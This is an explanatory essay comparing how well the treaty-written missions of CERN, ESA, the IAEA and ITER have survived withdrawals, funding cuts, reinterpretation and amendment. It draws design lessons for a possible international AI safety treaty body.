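# How durable are missions written into treaties? CERN, ITER, the IAEA, ESA and the case for an AI safety treaty body

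## What it means to write an organisation's mission into a treaty

Most organisations take their purpose from a company charter, a trust deed or a national law. A few that build or oversee powerful technology take it from a treaty between states. They include CERN, the particle physics laboratory at Geneva; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the European Space Agency (ESA); and ITER, a fusion energy project in southern France. Proposals for an international body on artificial intelligence often use one of these four as a model.

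If an AI developer, or a body that oversees AI developers, promised safety in a treaty, the promise would not necessarily outlast the same promise in a company charter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have so far relied on American company law. Governments are slow to change their agreements, while a company can often change its charter quickly. But some clauses in a treaty are much stricter than others, and the states that wrote them also run the organisation.

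### From signature to a working organisation

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds them under international law. Governments usually join in two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which shows that it accepts the text and intends to join but does not yet make the state a party. It then ratifies the treaty, which commits it to the obligations and in many countries requires parliament's approval first. After that approval, it deposits a document of ratification with the government or official the treaty names to record ratifications.

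Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Ten states signed ESA's founding convention on 30 May 1975, and Ireland signed on 31 December, according to ESA (2010). Sweden ratified it in April 1976, but France did not until 30 October 1980. All ten original signatories had to ratify the convention before it could come into force, so it took effect that day. The dates appear in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983).

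Each treaty sets its own threshold for coming into force, and the threshold shows which states the founders considered essential. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) needed ratification by seven states that together paid at least 75% of the budget, including Switzerland as host. The IAEA's statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ITER agreement needed ratification by all seven signatories. A rule like ITER's would give each leading AI power a veto over whether an AI treaty took effect. A looser rule might let the treaty start without the state whose companies matter most.

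Many treaties only set out what states owe one another. A founding treaty also creates a new organisation, which can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Lawyers also call this kind of treaty a charter, convention or statute. The treaty contains a mission clause, the article on what the organisation is for or must not do, and creates the posts and bodies that act under the treaty.

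Member states pay for the organisation and send delegates to a council, which votes on programmes, budgets and policy. At CERN and ESA, each state has one vote. ITER's council seeks consensus and, if it cannot reach it on a matter that does not need unanimity, uses votes weighted by contribution. The IAEA divides the work between a General Conference of all members and a smaller Board of Governors, which has 35 members according to CNN (2026). A director-general and staff run the organisation from day to day. At CERN, ITER and the IAEA, they may not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to pressure them.

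That promise protects the staff, but it does not protect the mission from the council, where governments are supposed to pursue their own policies. Member states can both rewrite the treaty and vote on how to apply it, so a founding treaty restrains them mainly by making them act together.

### The four missions and their wording

CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, it came into force on 29 September 1954, and CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members today. Article II limits CERN to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work, and provides that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". CERN must also publish its results or make them generally available. This gives the ban some support, because secret weapons research would also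 break the publication rule.

ESA develops satellites, launchers and other space systems. It grew out of two older European organisations, one for space research and one for launchers. Twenty-two states had ratified its convention by November 2015, and Slovenia's ratification law, published in the country's official gazette, Uradni list (2024), brings the number to 23. Under Article II, the agency promotes cooperation among European states in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". The word "exclusively" is strict, but "peaceful" is open to argument because the article does not define it. The article also does not contain the word "military", whereas CERN's clause names a kind of work to stay out of. A government could argue that a satellite which watches a border for troop movements helps to keep the peace.

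The IAEA mostly oversees technology that other people build. Its statute came into force on 29 July 1957, after the eighteenth ratification (IAEA, 2023). The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), printed on 24 November 2026, lists 182 members. Under Article II of the statute, the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose. This second duty covers only help that the agency gives, requests, supervises or controls, and not a state's other nuclear work. The agency checks compliance through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks that nuclear material has not gone to weapons.

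ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) on 21 November 2006, and it came into force on 24 October 2007. Article 2 sets the aim of showing that fusion energy for peaceful purposes is scientifically and technologically feasible. Article 20 goes further than the mission clauses of CERN, the IAEA and ESA, because it binds the members as well as the organisation. Both must use any material, equipment or technology from the project "solely for peaceful purposes", and neither may pass it to a third party for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful use. The members kept an exception for technology they develop on their own.

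These clauses fit AI loosely in one respect, because they are mostly about peaceful use, while an AI developer's safety promise is usually about not building systems that cause great harm by accident, by misuse or by escaping control. The treaties do cover safety in the ordinary engineering sense, but outside the mission clauses. The IAEA may adopt safety standards, and it can apply them to a state's own activities if that state asks. ITER, the only reactor among these projects, must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, so the safety rules are left to a national regulator. A ban on military work is also easier to check than a duty to be safe, since an outsider can at least ask who ordered the work and what it is for.

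### Entrenchment and durability

A mission's entrenchment is easy to confuse with its durability. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. Durability is how far the organisation still does what its mission clause meant when the founders adopted it, whether or not the text has changed. Readers can judge entrenchment from the treaty's text, but to judge durability they also have to look at what the organisation went on to do.

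At CERN, amending the convention requires far more agreement than making an ordinary decision. The council settles most questions by a simple majority of the states present and voting, and a majority of members makes a quorum. With 25 members, a decision can pass with 13 states present and as few as seven votes in favour. An amendment to the convention needs written acceptance from all 25.

The IAEA's work has shifted, although Articles II and III of its statute read as they did in 1956. The drafters expected the agency to act partly as a bank for nuclear material. Under Article IX, members could hand over uranium and plutonium, which the agency would store in depots spread out so that no region held too much. The drafters also specified that the word "staff" includes guards. The statute provided for inspections too, both of material the agency handled and in any state that asked for them.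 Today the agency is best known for its inspections. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, more than it has members, and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

It is debatable whether the IAEA has drifted from its mission or developed it. Inspections clearly serve the half of Article II about military use, and the phrase "at the request of a State" was broad enough to allow them. Someone concerned about weapons would call this a good outcome, but it happened because States asked for inspections, mostly as a result of later agreements, and not because the treaty's wording was fixed. An organisation could move away from its founders' purpose in the same way, without any change to its charter.

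At CERN, by contrast, the members amended the text and the purpose stayed the same. In the 1960s its physicists wanted an accelerator of about 300 gigaelectronvolts, roughly ten times the energy of their existing machine, and it needed a new site. According to a paper in the records of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the members could have founded another organisation but preferred to amend the convention so that CERN could have a second laboratory under the same council and committees. The changes took effect on 17 January 1971. The 1953 text, reprinted by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960), fixed the seat at Geneva, while the amended article allows the council to move it to the site of another CERN laboratory. The sentence on military requirements is identical in both versions.

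The number of amendments to a treaty is a poor measure of whether the organisation's mission has survived. A charter may go unamended for fifty years either because it protects the mission or because the members found they could do what they wanted without amending it.

### The routes by which a mission can be lost

A mission written into a treaty can fail in at least five ways, and only one of them involves changing the words.

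- Members can leave. All four treaties have an exit clause, though ITER's does not extend to Euratom, the host.
- Members can stay and hold back money. The United States and China between them owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, roughly US$250 million, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.
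- Members can amend the mission clause, with thresholds that run from two thirds of the members at the IAEA to every member at CERN and ITER.
- The organisation, or the states that run it, can reinterpret the clause, so that the same words come to permit work they once seemed to rule out. ESA has taken on defence work with its Article II unamended.
- The organisation can close, reach the end of its term, or become something else, such as a company with shareholders. ITER's agreement runs for 35 years, to 2042, unless its council extends it.

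These routes damage a mission in different ways. When members leave or don't pay their dues, the mission clause stays the same but the organisation loses the means to carry it out. Reinterpretation leaves the organisation well funded and busy, perhaps more so than before, but doing something else. Closure ends the work, while conversion may continue it under new owners who have different reasons for doing it.

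The durability of a mission in any of these charters therefore depends on the easiest way to depart from it. Suppose some members wanted CERN to accept research of military interest. They would need all 25 member states to delete the ban, but only 17, a two-thirds majority, to approve a new programme on the argument that it was pure research, whatever the armed forces might later do with it. They would presumably try for the 17 votes, which would leave the unanimity rule in place but untested.

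A route is "easy" if few states have to agree to it, if it takes little time and money, or if outsiders are unlikely to notice until it is too late to object. A late payment meets all three conditions. One finance ministry can decide on it alone, without ever calling the delay a policy. Withdrawal also requires only one state to act, but it is public and usually slow.

The rule gives an upper limit on the protection a charter offers. It does not predict whether anyone will use the easiest route, which also depends on whether anyone wants to. CERN's ban on military work may have lasted since 1953 because the founders entrenched it firmly, or because its members could do military research elsewhere and had little reason to bring it to Geneva. It is impossible to tell which from the text alone. An AI organisation would probably face a harder test, because the systems it built or inspected would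 be worth a great deal of money and of interest to armed forces, so some members would have a reason to look for a way out from the start.

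## Leaving the organisation, or staying and paying less

Any member of the four organisations, apart from ITER's host, can now give notice to leave. Each founding treaty ruled out withdrawal for an initial period, which ended in September 1961 for CERN, July 1962 for the IAEA, October 1986 for ESA and October 2017 for ITER. The terms of leaving in the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* still differ a good deal from those in the other three treaties.

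| | Earliest notice | When the exit takes effect | What the leaver still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | After seven years in force | End of the next financial year, or later if the leaver prefers | Dues until the exit takes effect. A minimum period in a programme can delay the exit |
| ESA | After six years | End of the next financial year | Its share of spending ESA had already committed under contracts, compensation for ESA property lost on its territory, and anything further the two sides settle |
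| IAEA | After five years, or whenever a member will not accept an amendment | No waiting period | Its budget contribution for that year, and its obligations under agency projects |
| ITER | After ten years, and never for Euratom, the host | End of the next financial year | Its full share of construction, plus its share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation |

A government that gives notice to leave CERN, ESA or ITER remains a member, and keeps paying, until the end of the following year. This takes between one and two years, depending on the month it gives notice, and a new government may reverse the decision in that time. The IAEA has no such delay. Its members have a specific right to leave if they reject an amendment, but that right no longer adds much, because any member has been free to leave for any reason since 1962.

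ITER's ten-year bar on withdrawal would have covered all of construction if the project had kept to its first schedule. Early projections had construction ending in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), a briefing for the United States Congress. The reactor is still unfinished and full operation is now due in 2039, but six of the seven members have been free to leave since 2017. However, the treaty also requires each member to pay its share of construction even if it leaves. If an AI treaty barred withdrawal for a fixed number of years and the work it protected took longer than planned, members could likewise leave before the work was finished.

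### The two states that left CERN

Yugoslavia, one of CERN's twelve founders, gave formal notice on 29 September 1961 that it would leave, seven years to the day after the convention came into force. According to CERN's *Member states*, it had struggled to pay its yearly contributions and had informally warned the council in May. It left at the end of the year. CERN's main accelerator was already running, and scientists from Yugoslavia continued to work with the laboratory, according to CERN's short history of Serbian involvement. Serbia became a member in 2019.

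Spain joined in 1961 and soon asked to pay less. CERN's *Spain quits* reports that CERN cut Spain's contributions by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. In September 1966 Spain asked for a further 35% off from 1967, and the finance committee refused. Spain still received a 20% reduction for 1967 and the same level for 1968, according to *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*, a 2023 talk by Manuel Aguilar-Benitez, a physicist who helped rebuild particle physics in Spain. In the summer of 1968 Spain asked for 50% off for the next five years and said it would otherwise leave. Its membership ended on 31 December.

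Spain left mainly because of the cost. According to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982), members' dues were rising every year to pay for the Super Proton Synchrotron, the machine for which CERN later amended its convention. Spain had also offered a site for the accelerator at El Escorial, near Madrid, but the site did not reach the shortlist. Aguilar-Benitez mentions the disappointment but suspects it was more an excuse for leaving than a cause.

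CERN lost little when Spain left. Spain's full share was about 4% of the budget, it had not paid that much for five years, and the remaining members went ahead and built the accelerator. Most of the damage was in Spain. Aguilar-Benitez recalls that senior researchers left the national nuclear laboratory, and that some of the doctoral students working at CERN stayed there or moved to other laboratories. Jarlskog (2003), in *Particle physics is thriving in Spain*, dates the real start of Spanish experimental particle physics to 1983, the year Spain returned. Twenty years later, Spain had about 270 experimenters and 150 theorists in the field.

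Yugoslavia and Spain both left at the end of the year in which they gave notice. Under the wording in force since 1971, each would have had to stay and keep paying for another year.

CERN took Spain back on easy terms, with a reduced contribution that rose over six years from 30% to 83% of the normal amount. Even so, Spain paid late in 1992 and 1993, got another temporary reduction in 1994, and paid late again in 2011 and 2012. Aguilar-Benitez concluded that "Spain is not the most reliable partner". In November 2012 CERN's director-general put the debt at 137 million Swiss francs, which would be about nineteen months' contributions at Spain's 2023 rate of 85.3 million a year. A CERN member loses its vote only when it owes more than two years' contributions, so a state can fall a long way behind without any formal penalty.

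### Britain and Austria: threatening to go

In June 1985 a British review group under the chemist John Kendrew recommended that Britain spend 25% less on particle physics by 1991. The group assumed that Britain could not reasonably leave CERN before the laboratory finished its next big machine, the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), in 1989. It said Britain should stay after that only if membership cost significantly less. A minister repeated this condition to Parliament in November, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of debates.

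Part of the trouble was that Britain's dues had risen by almost a third. CERN's director-general, Herwig Schopper, told Physics Today (*British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN*) that a recalculation based on national income had raised Britain's contribution by about 15%, and that the fall of the pound against the Swiss franc had then added another 15%. The British research council had to find the money from the budgets of other sciences. Schopper pointed out that many other members kept their CERN contribution in a separate budget line, where it did not compete with anything else. This arrangement was purely domestic, but it probably did more for CERN's security in those countries than the exit clause did.

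Britain could not pay 25% less on its own, because CERN sets dues on a common scale. Unless two thirds of the members agreed to treat Britain as a special case, CERN would have had to cut its whole budget by a quarter to cut Britain's bill by a quarter. The Oxford physicist Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who had advised Kendrew's group, made this objection on the day the report came out. Under the common scale, a British exit would also have cost CERN less than British membership on Kendrew's terms, because Britain paid less than a quarter of the budget.

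CERN responded to Britain's threat to leave by agreeing to an outside review of its management, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam. Some in other member states, including the German science minister, also wanted savings. The review disappointed Britain at first. Its interim report urged CERN to cut 500 of its 3,500 staff within two years, but paying people to leave would have raised costs in the short term, according to Turney's *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*. In December 1987 the British government told Parliament that it wished to remain if CERN could offer "a sound basis for doing so" (Hansard, 1987).

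A year later Britain announced that it would stay. By then the council had agreed on a new formula for dues, starting in 1990, that lowered Britain's contribution mainly at Italy's expense. Physics Today reported in January 1989 that the council had also granted 230 early departures and planned to reduce the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996. The education secretary, Kenneth Baker, judged this "sufficient progress" in Hansard (1988), but said that some matters were outstanding and that Britain's delegate had told the council where it still had to reduce the cost to members. LEP was nearly complete, and the mission clause had never been in question. Britain had secured lower dues and staff cuts in three and a half years without giving notice of withdrawal.

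Austria's attempt to leave CERN in 2009 lasted eleven days and changed nothing in CERN's programme. On 7 May the science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave after more than fifty years. CERN was receiving 70% of Austria's money for international cooperation in the natural sciences, according to a ministry spokesman cited in Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009), and Hahn wanted to spend the €16 million a year elsewhere. Over 30,000 people signed a petition started by Austrian scientists, according to CERN Bulletin's *The voice of Austrians at CERN*. *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009) reported that the chancellor, Werner Faymann, overruled Hahn on 18 May.

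The petition worked because Austria had physicists with careers at stake and a public that had heard of the Large Hadron Collider, which was due to start experiments that autumn. An AI inspectorate would have fewer such defenders. It would mostly benefit people who never deal with it, while the companies it inspected might be glad to see their government leave.

### Russia at CERN and at ITER

CERN has also ended relationships itself. Russia was never a member, but it had observer status and a five-year cooperation agreement that renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse because of the invasion of Ukraine, and cooperation ended on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia, according to CERN (2023). The decision needed a two-thirds majority, which meant 16 of the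 23 members. In a secret ballot, 17 voted against continuing and six abstained, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024).

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion. CERN's management warned the council that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists still there in 2023 were critical to running the Large Hadron Collider, but the council went ahead anyway. The remaining partners had to take over 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million in equipment for upgrades, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The annual sum is less than 0.2% of CERN's budget. About 90 scientists could stay because they found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at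 Dubna, near Moscow, although nearly 80% of that institute's budget comes from Russia.

Some physicists thought the decision to stop working with Russia betrayed CERN's purpose. John Ellis, a theorist who worked there for 38 years, told The Geneva Observer that CERN had been "built as a force for peace". But the convention does not give CERN that task. Article II provides for collaboration "among European States" in pure research, and the decision is consistent with that wording.

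Russia remains a full member of ITER with a seat on the council. The agreement has no article on expelling or suspending a member, and Russia would have to ratify any amendment adding one. Russia also makes parts of the reactor. Each member supplies different components, so if one left, the others would have to replace whatever it had not delivered.

The treaties of CERN and ESA allow two thirds of the members to end the membership of a state that fails to fulfil its obligations. The IAEA can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a vote of two thirds of those voting, if its board recommends it. These rules punish breaches of the organisation's own treaty, and they probably would not cover a member that invaded its neighbour but paid its dues. CERN avoided this problem with Russia because Russia was not a party to its treaty. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether members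 can expel a state. If they cannot, a hostile state keeps its veto, but if they can, a majority may use the power against a state that merely disagrees with it.

### Exit without notice: the United States and ITER

A state that stops paying can get most of the benefits of leaving without waiting out a notice period. The United States has done this to ITER more than once, and Congress, rather than the president or the State Department, made the decisive cuts.

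In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia were designing ITER under an agreement that ran out on 21 July 1998. The other three extended it for three years. The US Department of Energy wanted to sign too, but Congress insisted on approving the extension first, according to Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo* (1998). The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1998) reported that the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed a one-year extension for the United States alone in September, and that Congress then cut the ITER budget from over $50 million to $12.2 million, to be spent on finishing existing tasks and closing the project down. Accounts date the American exit to either 1998 or 1999, since it is hard to say whether the country left when the money stopped or when the extension ran out.

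After the United States left ITER, Europe, Japan and Russia continued the project and slightly reduced the machine's technical aims, according to a later account by the US National Academies. Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003) reported that the expected price had fallen from about $10 billion in 1998 to $5 billion by the time the United States asked to return. The American exit was not the only reason for the cuts, since the projected cost had alarmed all the partners and they had already postponed construction to look for savings. By the time President George W. Bush decided to rejoin the negotiations in January 2003, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003), the project had survived for about four years without a major partner.

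Two months after the ITER agreement came into force in 2007, Congress cut that year's planned American contribution of $160 million to the equivalent of $37 million in 2023 dollars, the Congressional Research Service found. Funding recovered to $180 million the next year and reached $255 million in 2014, but fell from $147 million in 2016 to $62 million in 2017 before rising again. The treaty barred withdrawal during both of the lowest-funded years on record, so it kept the United States in the organisation but did not prevent cuts to its contributions.

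It is hard to say how much these gaps delayed the reactor. Members contribute much of their share as finished components, so the effect of a funding shortfall may only appear years later, when a part arrives late. The Congressional Research Service blames ITER's delays on technical difficulty, the division of work among many partners, management problems, cost overruns and the pandemic. American underpayment was at most one of several causes.

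### What a 9% partner would save by leaving ITER

The arithmetic of withdrawal helps to explain why a reluctant member would rather underpay than leave. The United States, for example, bears about 9% of ITER's construction costs and has agreed to pay 13% of its operating costs. If a partner in that position gave notice in December 2026, its membership would end on 31 December 2027, assuming ITER's financial year is the calendar year.

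If the United States left ITER, it would still owe its full share of construction costs. The Congressional Research Service puts that share at $6.5 billion in 2023 dollars, of which the United States had spent $2.9 billion by the end of 2023. Congress provided $240 million for 2024. If it provided the same in 2025 and 2026, the United States would have spent about $3.6 billion by the time it gave notice and would still owe $2.9 billion, in cash and hardware, over the years to 2040.

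The partner would save money later, avoiding $13 million of every $100 million that ITER spent on operation. It would also avoid its share of decommissioning costs, because the agreement charges a departing member for these only if it leaves after operation has begun. But it would lose its vote and, presumably, its place in the experiments at about the time the machine it had helped pay for began to produce results.

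The other six members would have to cover the missing $13 million. If they split it in proportion to their existing shares, each member's operating bill would rise by 13/87, or about 15%. Only a unanimous council can change the shares, though, so any of the six could hold out for a better deal.

All of this assumes that the departing member pays its debts. If it refused, the others would also face the $2.9 billion, and the hardware might be harder to replace than the money. By May 2024 the United States had delivered 60% of its planned hardware. The rest included much of the reactor's cooling system, due in 2029, and the system that processes exhaust gases, due in 2030. Another member would need years to design and build substitutes. The agreement provides for consultation and mediation in a dispute, but for arbitration only if both sides consent. Although the construction debt is a legal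 obligation, no court has automatic power to enforce it.

By contrast, a government that stayed in and halved its $240 million appropriation would have $120 million more to spend that same year. It would keep its council seat and its right to the results.

### Losing the vote, and choosing what to pay for

CERN, ESA and the IAEA all take away the vote of a member that falls too far behind on its contributions. ESA is the strictest. A state loses its vote there once its arrears exceed its contributions for the current year, and it can lose its vote on a single programme by falling behind on that programme alone. At CERN the limit is the contributions for the current and previous years combined. At the IAEA a state loses its vote once its arrears equal its contributions for the preceding two years. All three can waive the penalty if the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. ITER's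 agreement has no such penalty.

Under these limits, a member that provided a quarter of the IAEA's budget could run up a debt of nearly half a year's total spending before it lost its vote, and by then the agency would be cutting inspections. It could also pay just enough each year to stay under the limit. Losing the vote may not matter much to such a state, since the other members need its money and will listen to it whether or not it votes. The rule probably works best on small and medium-sized contributors, whose debts do the least harm.

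CERN and ESA can also lawfully lower a state's dues because of special circumstances if two thirds of the members agree, as CERN did for Spain. A state that can get temporary relief has less reason to leave or default, though Spain's experience suggests that relief helps only if the state wants to stay.

ESA gives its members much more freedom to pay less, because they can choose which optional programmes to fund. Every member must pay for the mandatory activities, which include the science programme, technological research and education. These contributions are based on national income, and no state pays more than 25% of the total. Launchers and most other large projects are optional. A member takes part in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested, in which case it neither pays for the programme nor votes on it.

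The system had a serious test in November 1987, when ESA's members met at The Hague to approve a ten-year plan costing about $15 billion. The plan covered the Ariane 5 rocket, a small space plane called Hermes, and Columbus, the European parts of a space station. Britain refused to join, and Physics Today reported that the other members divided the cost among themselves. France took 45% of Ariane 5 and of Hermes, while Germany took the largest share of Columbus, at 38%. If ESA had required every member to pay for every programme, Britain's refusal could have blocked the plan or driven Britain out. The following year Britain contributed £250 million to Columbus, about 5% of its cost, in exchange for leading the work on a polar-orbiting satellite.

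No state has ever left ESA, and optional funding is probably a large part of the reason. A government that dislikes a project can stay out of it without quarrelling with the whole agency. But this also lets members steer the agency by choosing what to fund, without amending the mission clause. A programme that serves the founders' purpose but doesn't interest any member's industry can lose all its funding while the agency grows.

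ESA's founders protected the science programme by making it mandatory, and the council sets funding for all mandatory activities five years ahead by unanimous vote. But the need for unanimity also lets one reluctant state stop the budget from growing. CERN's convention is less strict, because a member may stay out of some programmes but must take part in at least one within the basic programme. If an AI organisation had an optional budget, members could pay for shared computing power and decline to pay for safety testing without breaking the treaty.

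### How often states withdraw

CERN and ITER provide only a few cases, all in expensive physics. *Hello, goodbye* (2019), by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, covers the membership of 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and reports about 200 withdrawals. That average is fewer than one for every two organisations over some seventy years, and CERN is above it with two.

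They then used statistical models to test which conditions made a withdrawal more likely. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when they had lost influence in the organisation, or when an important member had already left. The likelihood also depended on how democratic the country and the organisation were. Nationalist governments were not the main driver of past exits, although many commentators had blamed rising nationalism after Britain voted to leave the European Union.

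Such a study can show what tends to accompany withdrawal, but it cannot prove what caused any one exit. Spain in 1968 and Yugoslavia in 1961 fit the pattern poorly, as both seem to have left because of the cost. The finding that departures tend to follow one another is more worrying for an AI body, because a few states would be home to most of the relevant companies and one state's exit could remove the others' reason to accept limits. The sample also includes only formal withdrawals, so it would miss the American budget cuts of 2008 and 2017.

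In a later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas extended the work to 534 organisations and more than a century of history. They argue that states often use exit, or the threat of it, to negotiate changes in the organisation, and that leaving damages their reputation and loses them cooperation elsewhere. Britain's dealings with CERN in the 1980s fit this account closely.

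If states often leave as a bargaining move, some should come back, and several have. Spain returned to CERN after fourteen years and the United States to ITER after about four. The United States has also twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural organisation, and is due to leave a third time at the end of December 2026. But North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and has not rejoined. An organisation can change a good deal while a member is away, as ITER's design did, and a returning state has to accept what the others decided.

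The largest recent wave of withdrawals came from the United States. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them United Nations bodies. The list included the UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but not the IAEA or ITER. The United States does not belong to CERN or ESA.

The United States has not been generous to the two organisations it belongs to, the IAEA and ITER. Its late payments, with those of other members, brought the IAEA close to a funding crisis in the summer of 2026. In June the administration's budget request for 2027 proposed cutting fusion research by roughly $40 million (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*). The request covers all American fusion research and Congress makes the final decision, so it is unclear whether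 ITER's share will fall.

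## Changing the charter's text or extending its term

Changing the wording of the mission requires a treaty amendment. At CERN, ESA and ITER, every member has to accept it, so a single government can block a change. At the IAEA, two thirds of the members have to accept it, and the change then binds the rest as well.

### How an amendment passes

At CERN any member can propose an amendment. The president of the council tells the other members about it at least three months before the council discusses it, and the council then decides whether to recommend it. A simple majority of those voting is enough at this stage, because CERN's convention doesn't require a special majority. Every member must then accept the amendment in writing, and it takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance arrives. ESA follows almost the same steps, with the French government collecting the acceptances. ITER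 is stricter, because its council must recommend the amendment unanimously before the members ratify it. A government that dislikes a change can therefore block it in the council or refuse to ratify it.

Article XVIII of the IAEA's statute, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), sets out the amendment procedure. The director general sends a proposed amendment to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it, and the Board of Governors comments. The conference must approve the amendment by two thirds of those present and voting. Then two thirds of all members must accept it under their own constitutional rules, which often requires a vote in parliament. With 182 members, that takes 122 acceptances. The amendment then binds all members, including those that voted against it, though a member unwilling to accept it may withdraw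 from the agency.

On paper, this gives the IAEA's mission clause much less protection than CERN's. If 122 governments wanted to drop the duty to keep the agency's help out of weapons programmes, the other 60 would have to accept the new Article II or withdraw. Each state has one vote whatever it pays, so the 122 might include none of the large contributors, and even the United States and China could not veto the amendment. They could leave or pay late, though, and the majority would know this before it voted.

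CERN and ESA also keep some of their rules in attached documents that are easier to change. CERN's council can amend the financial protocol by a two-thirds majority of the members, without national governments having to accept the change afterwards. It did so at its first session, on 8 October 1954, and the change took effect the same day. It did so again on 22 December 1970, and that change took effect 26 days later. ESA's council can amend four of the convention's five annexes, those on finance, optional programmes, national programmes and industrial policy, if every member votes in favour, not counting any that have lost their vote through arrears. In both organisations, the attached rules may not conflict with the convention.

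An AI treaty would probably need something similar. The amount of computing power that brings a model under inspection, for example, could be out of date within a year or two, and members may not want to wait for every parliament to approve a new figure. But a council could raise the figure until inspections covered hardly any models, without changing the mission clause.

### What the members have changed

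CERN has revised its convention once, to provide for the second laboratory. The council recommended the revision in December 1967, and it came into force a little over three years later. Spain left CERN in the meantime, so the remaining members presumably no longer needed its acceptance. A withdrawal can therefore make unanimity easier to reach, particularly if the departing state objects to the change.

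The revision changed Article II but kept its ban on military work. The amended article allows "one or more" laboratories and lists the new accelerator among CERN's programmes. It also lets the council approve any other programme of the same general kind by a two-thirds majority. CERN has since built the Large Electron-Positron collider and the Large Hadron Collider without amending the convention again.

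ESA's council changed annexes to the agency's convention in 1995, 2001, 2005 and 2009. As of the convention's 2010 edition, ESA listed no amendments to the articles, including Article II on peaceful purposes.

The IAEA has amended its statute three times. According to the IAEA's *Statute*, the amendments took effect on 31 January 1963, 1 June 1973 and 28 December 1989, and all three changed Article VI, which sets out who sits on the Board of Governors. The General Conference approved two more in 1999, one on the board and one on the budget, but neither is in force yet.

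So CERN's amendment is the only one at these three organisations known to have changed a mission clause, and it gave CERN more ways to pursue the same purpose. The lists contain only amendments that the members approved, so we can't tell from them whether any government ever proposed something more drastic. The IAEA's General Conference can also order a review of the whole statute by a simple majority, but any new wording would still have to pass both two-thirds votes.

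Governments seem to care more about who sits on the IAEA's board than about the wording of Article II. This makes sense because the board decides how the agency applies the article and can reinterpret it without an amendment.

### The amendment that has waited since 1999

The General Conference approved the pending change to Article VI on 1 October 1999. It would enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, according to a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office. Under the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), 18 seats would go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, up from 13 now, and the conference would elect the other 25.

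Governments took years to agree on the text. They were already negotiating in September 1994, when the conference asked the board to continue its consultations, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute*. In the IAEA's record of a board meeting five years later, the Moroccan governor said the main difficulty was that Eastern Europe and Latin America both claimed a one-third share in a single rotating seat. Argentina's governor replied that nearly every region had a legitimate claim, because the regions in Article VI dated from a world that no longer existed.

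The members then had to accept the amendment, and most have not. By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger accepted in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which brought the total to 70, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The agency also grew, and in September 2026 the General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd member, as the Chinese news site 华声在线 reported in *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026). With 182 members the threshold is 122, so the amendment still needs 52 more acceptances, the same number as in June 2025.

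Acceptances have slowed, so any estimate of how long those 52 would take depends on which years it is based on. Forty-one states had accepted by the end of 2004, 19 more did so in the next ten years, and only ten did so between the start of 2015 and June 2026.

- At the average pace since October 1999, about 2.6 acceptances a year, the remaining 52 would take about 20 years, until 2046.
- At the pace since the start of 2005, about 1.4 a year, they would take about 38 years, until 2064.
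- At the pace since the start of 2015, about 0.9 a year, they would take about 59 years, until 2085.

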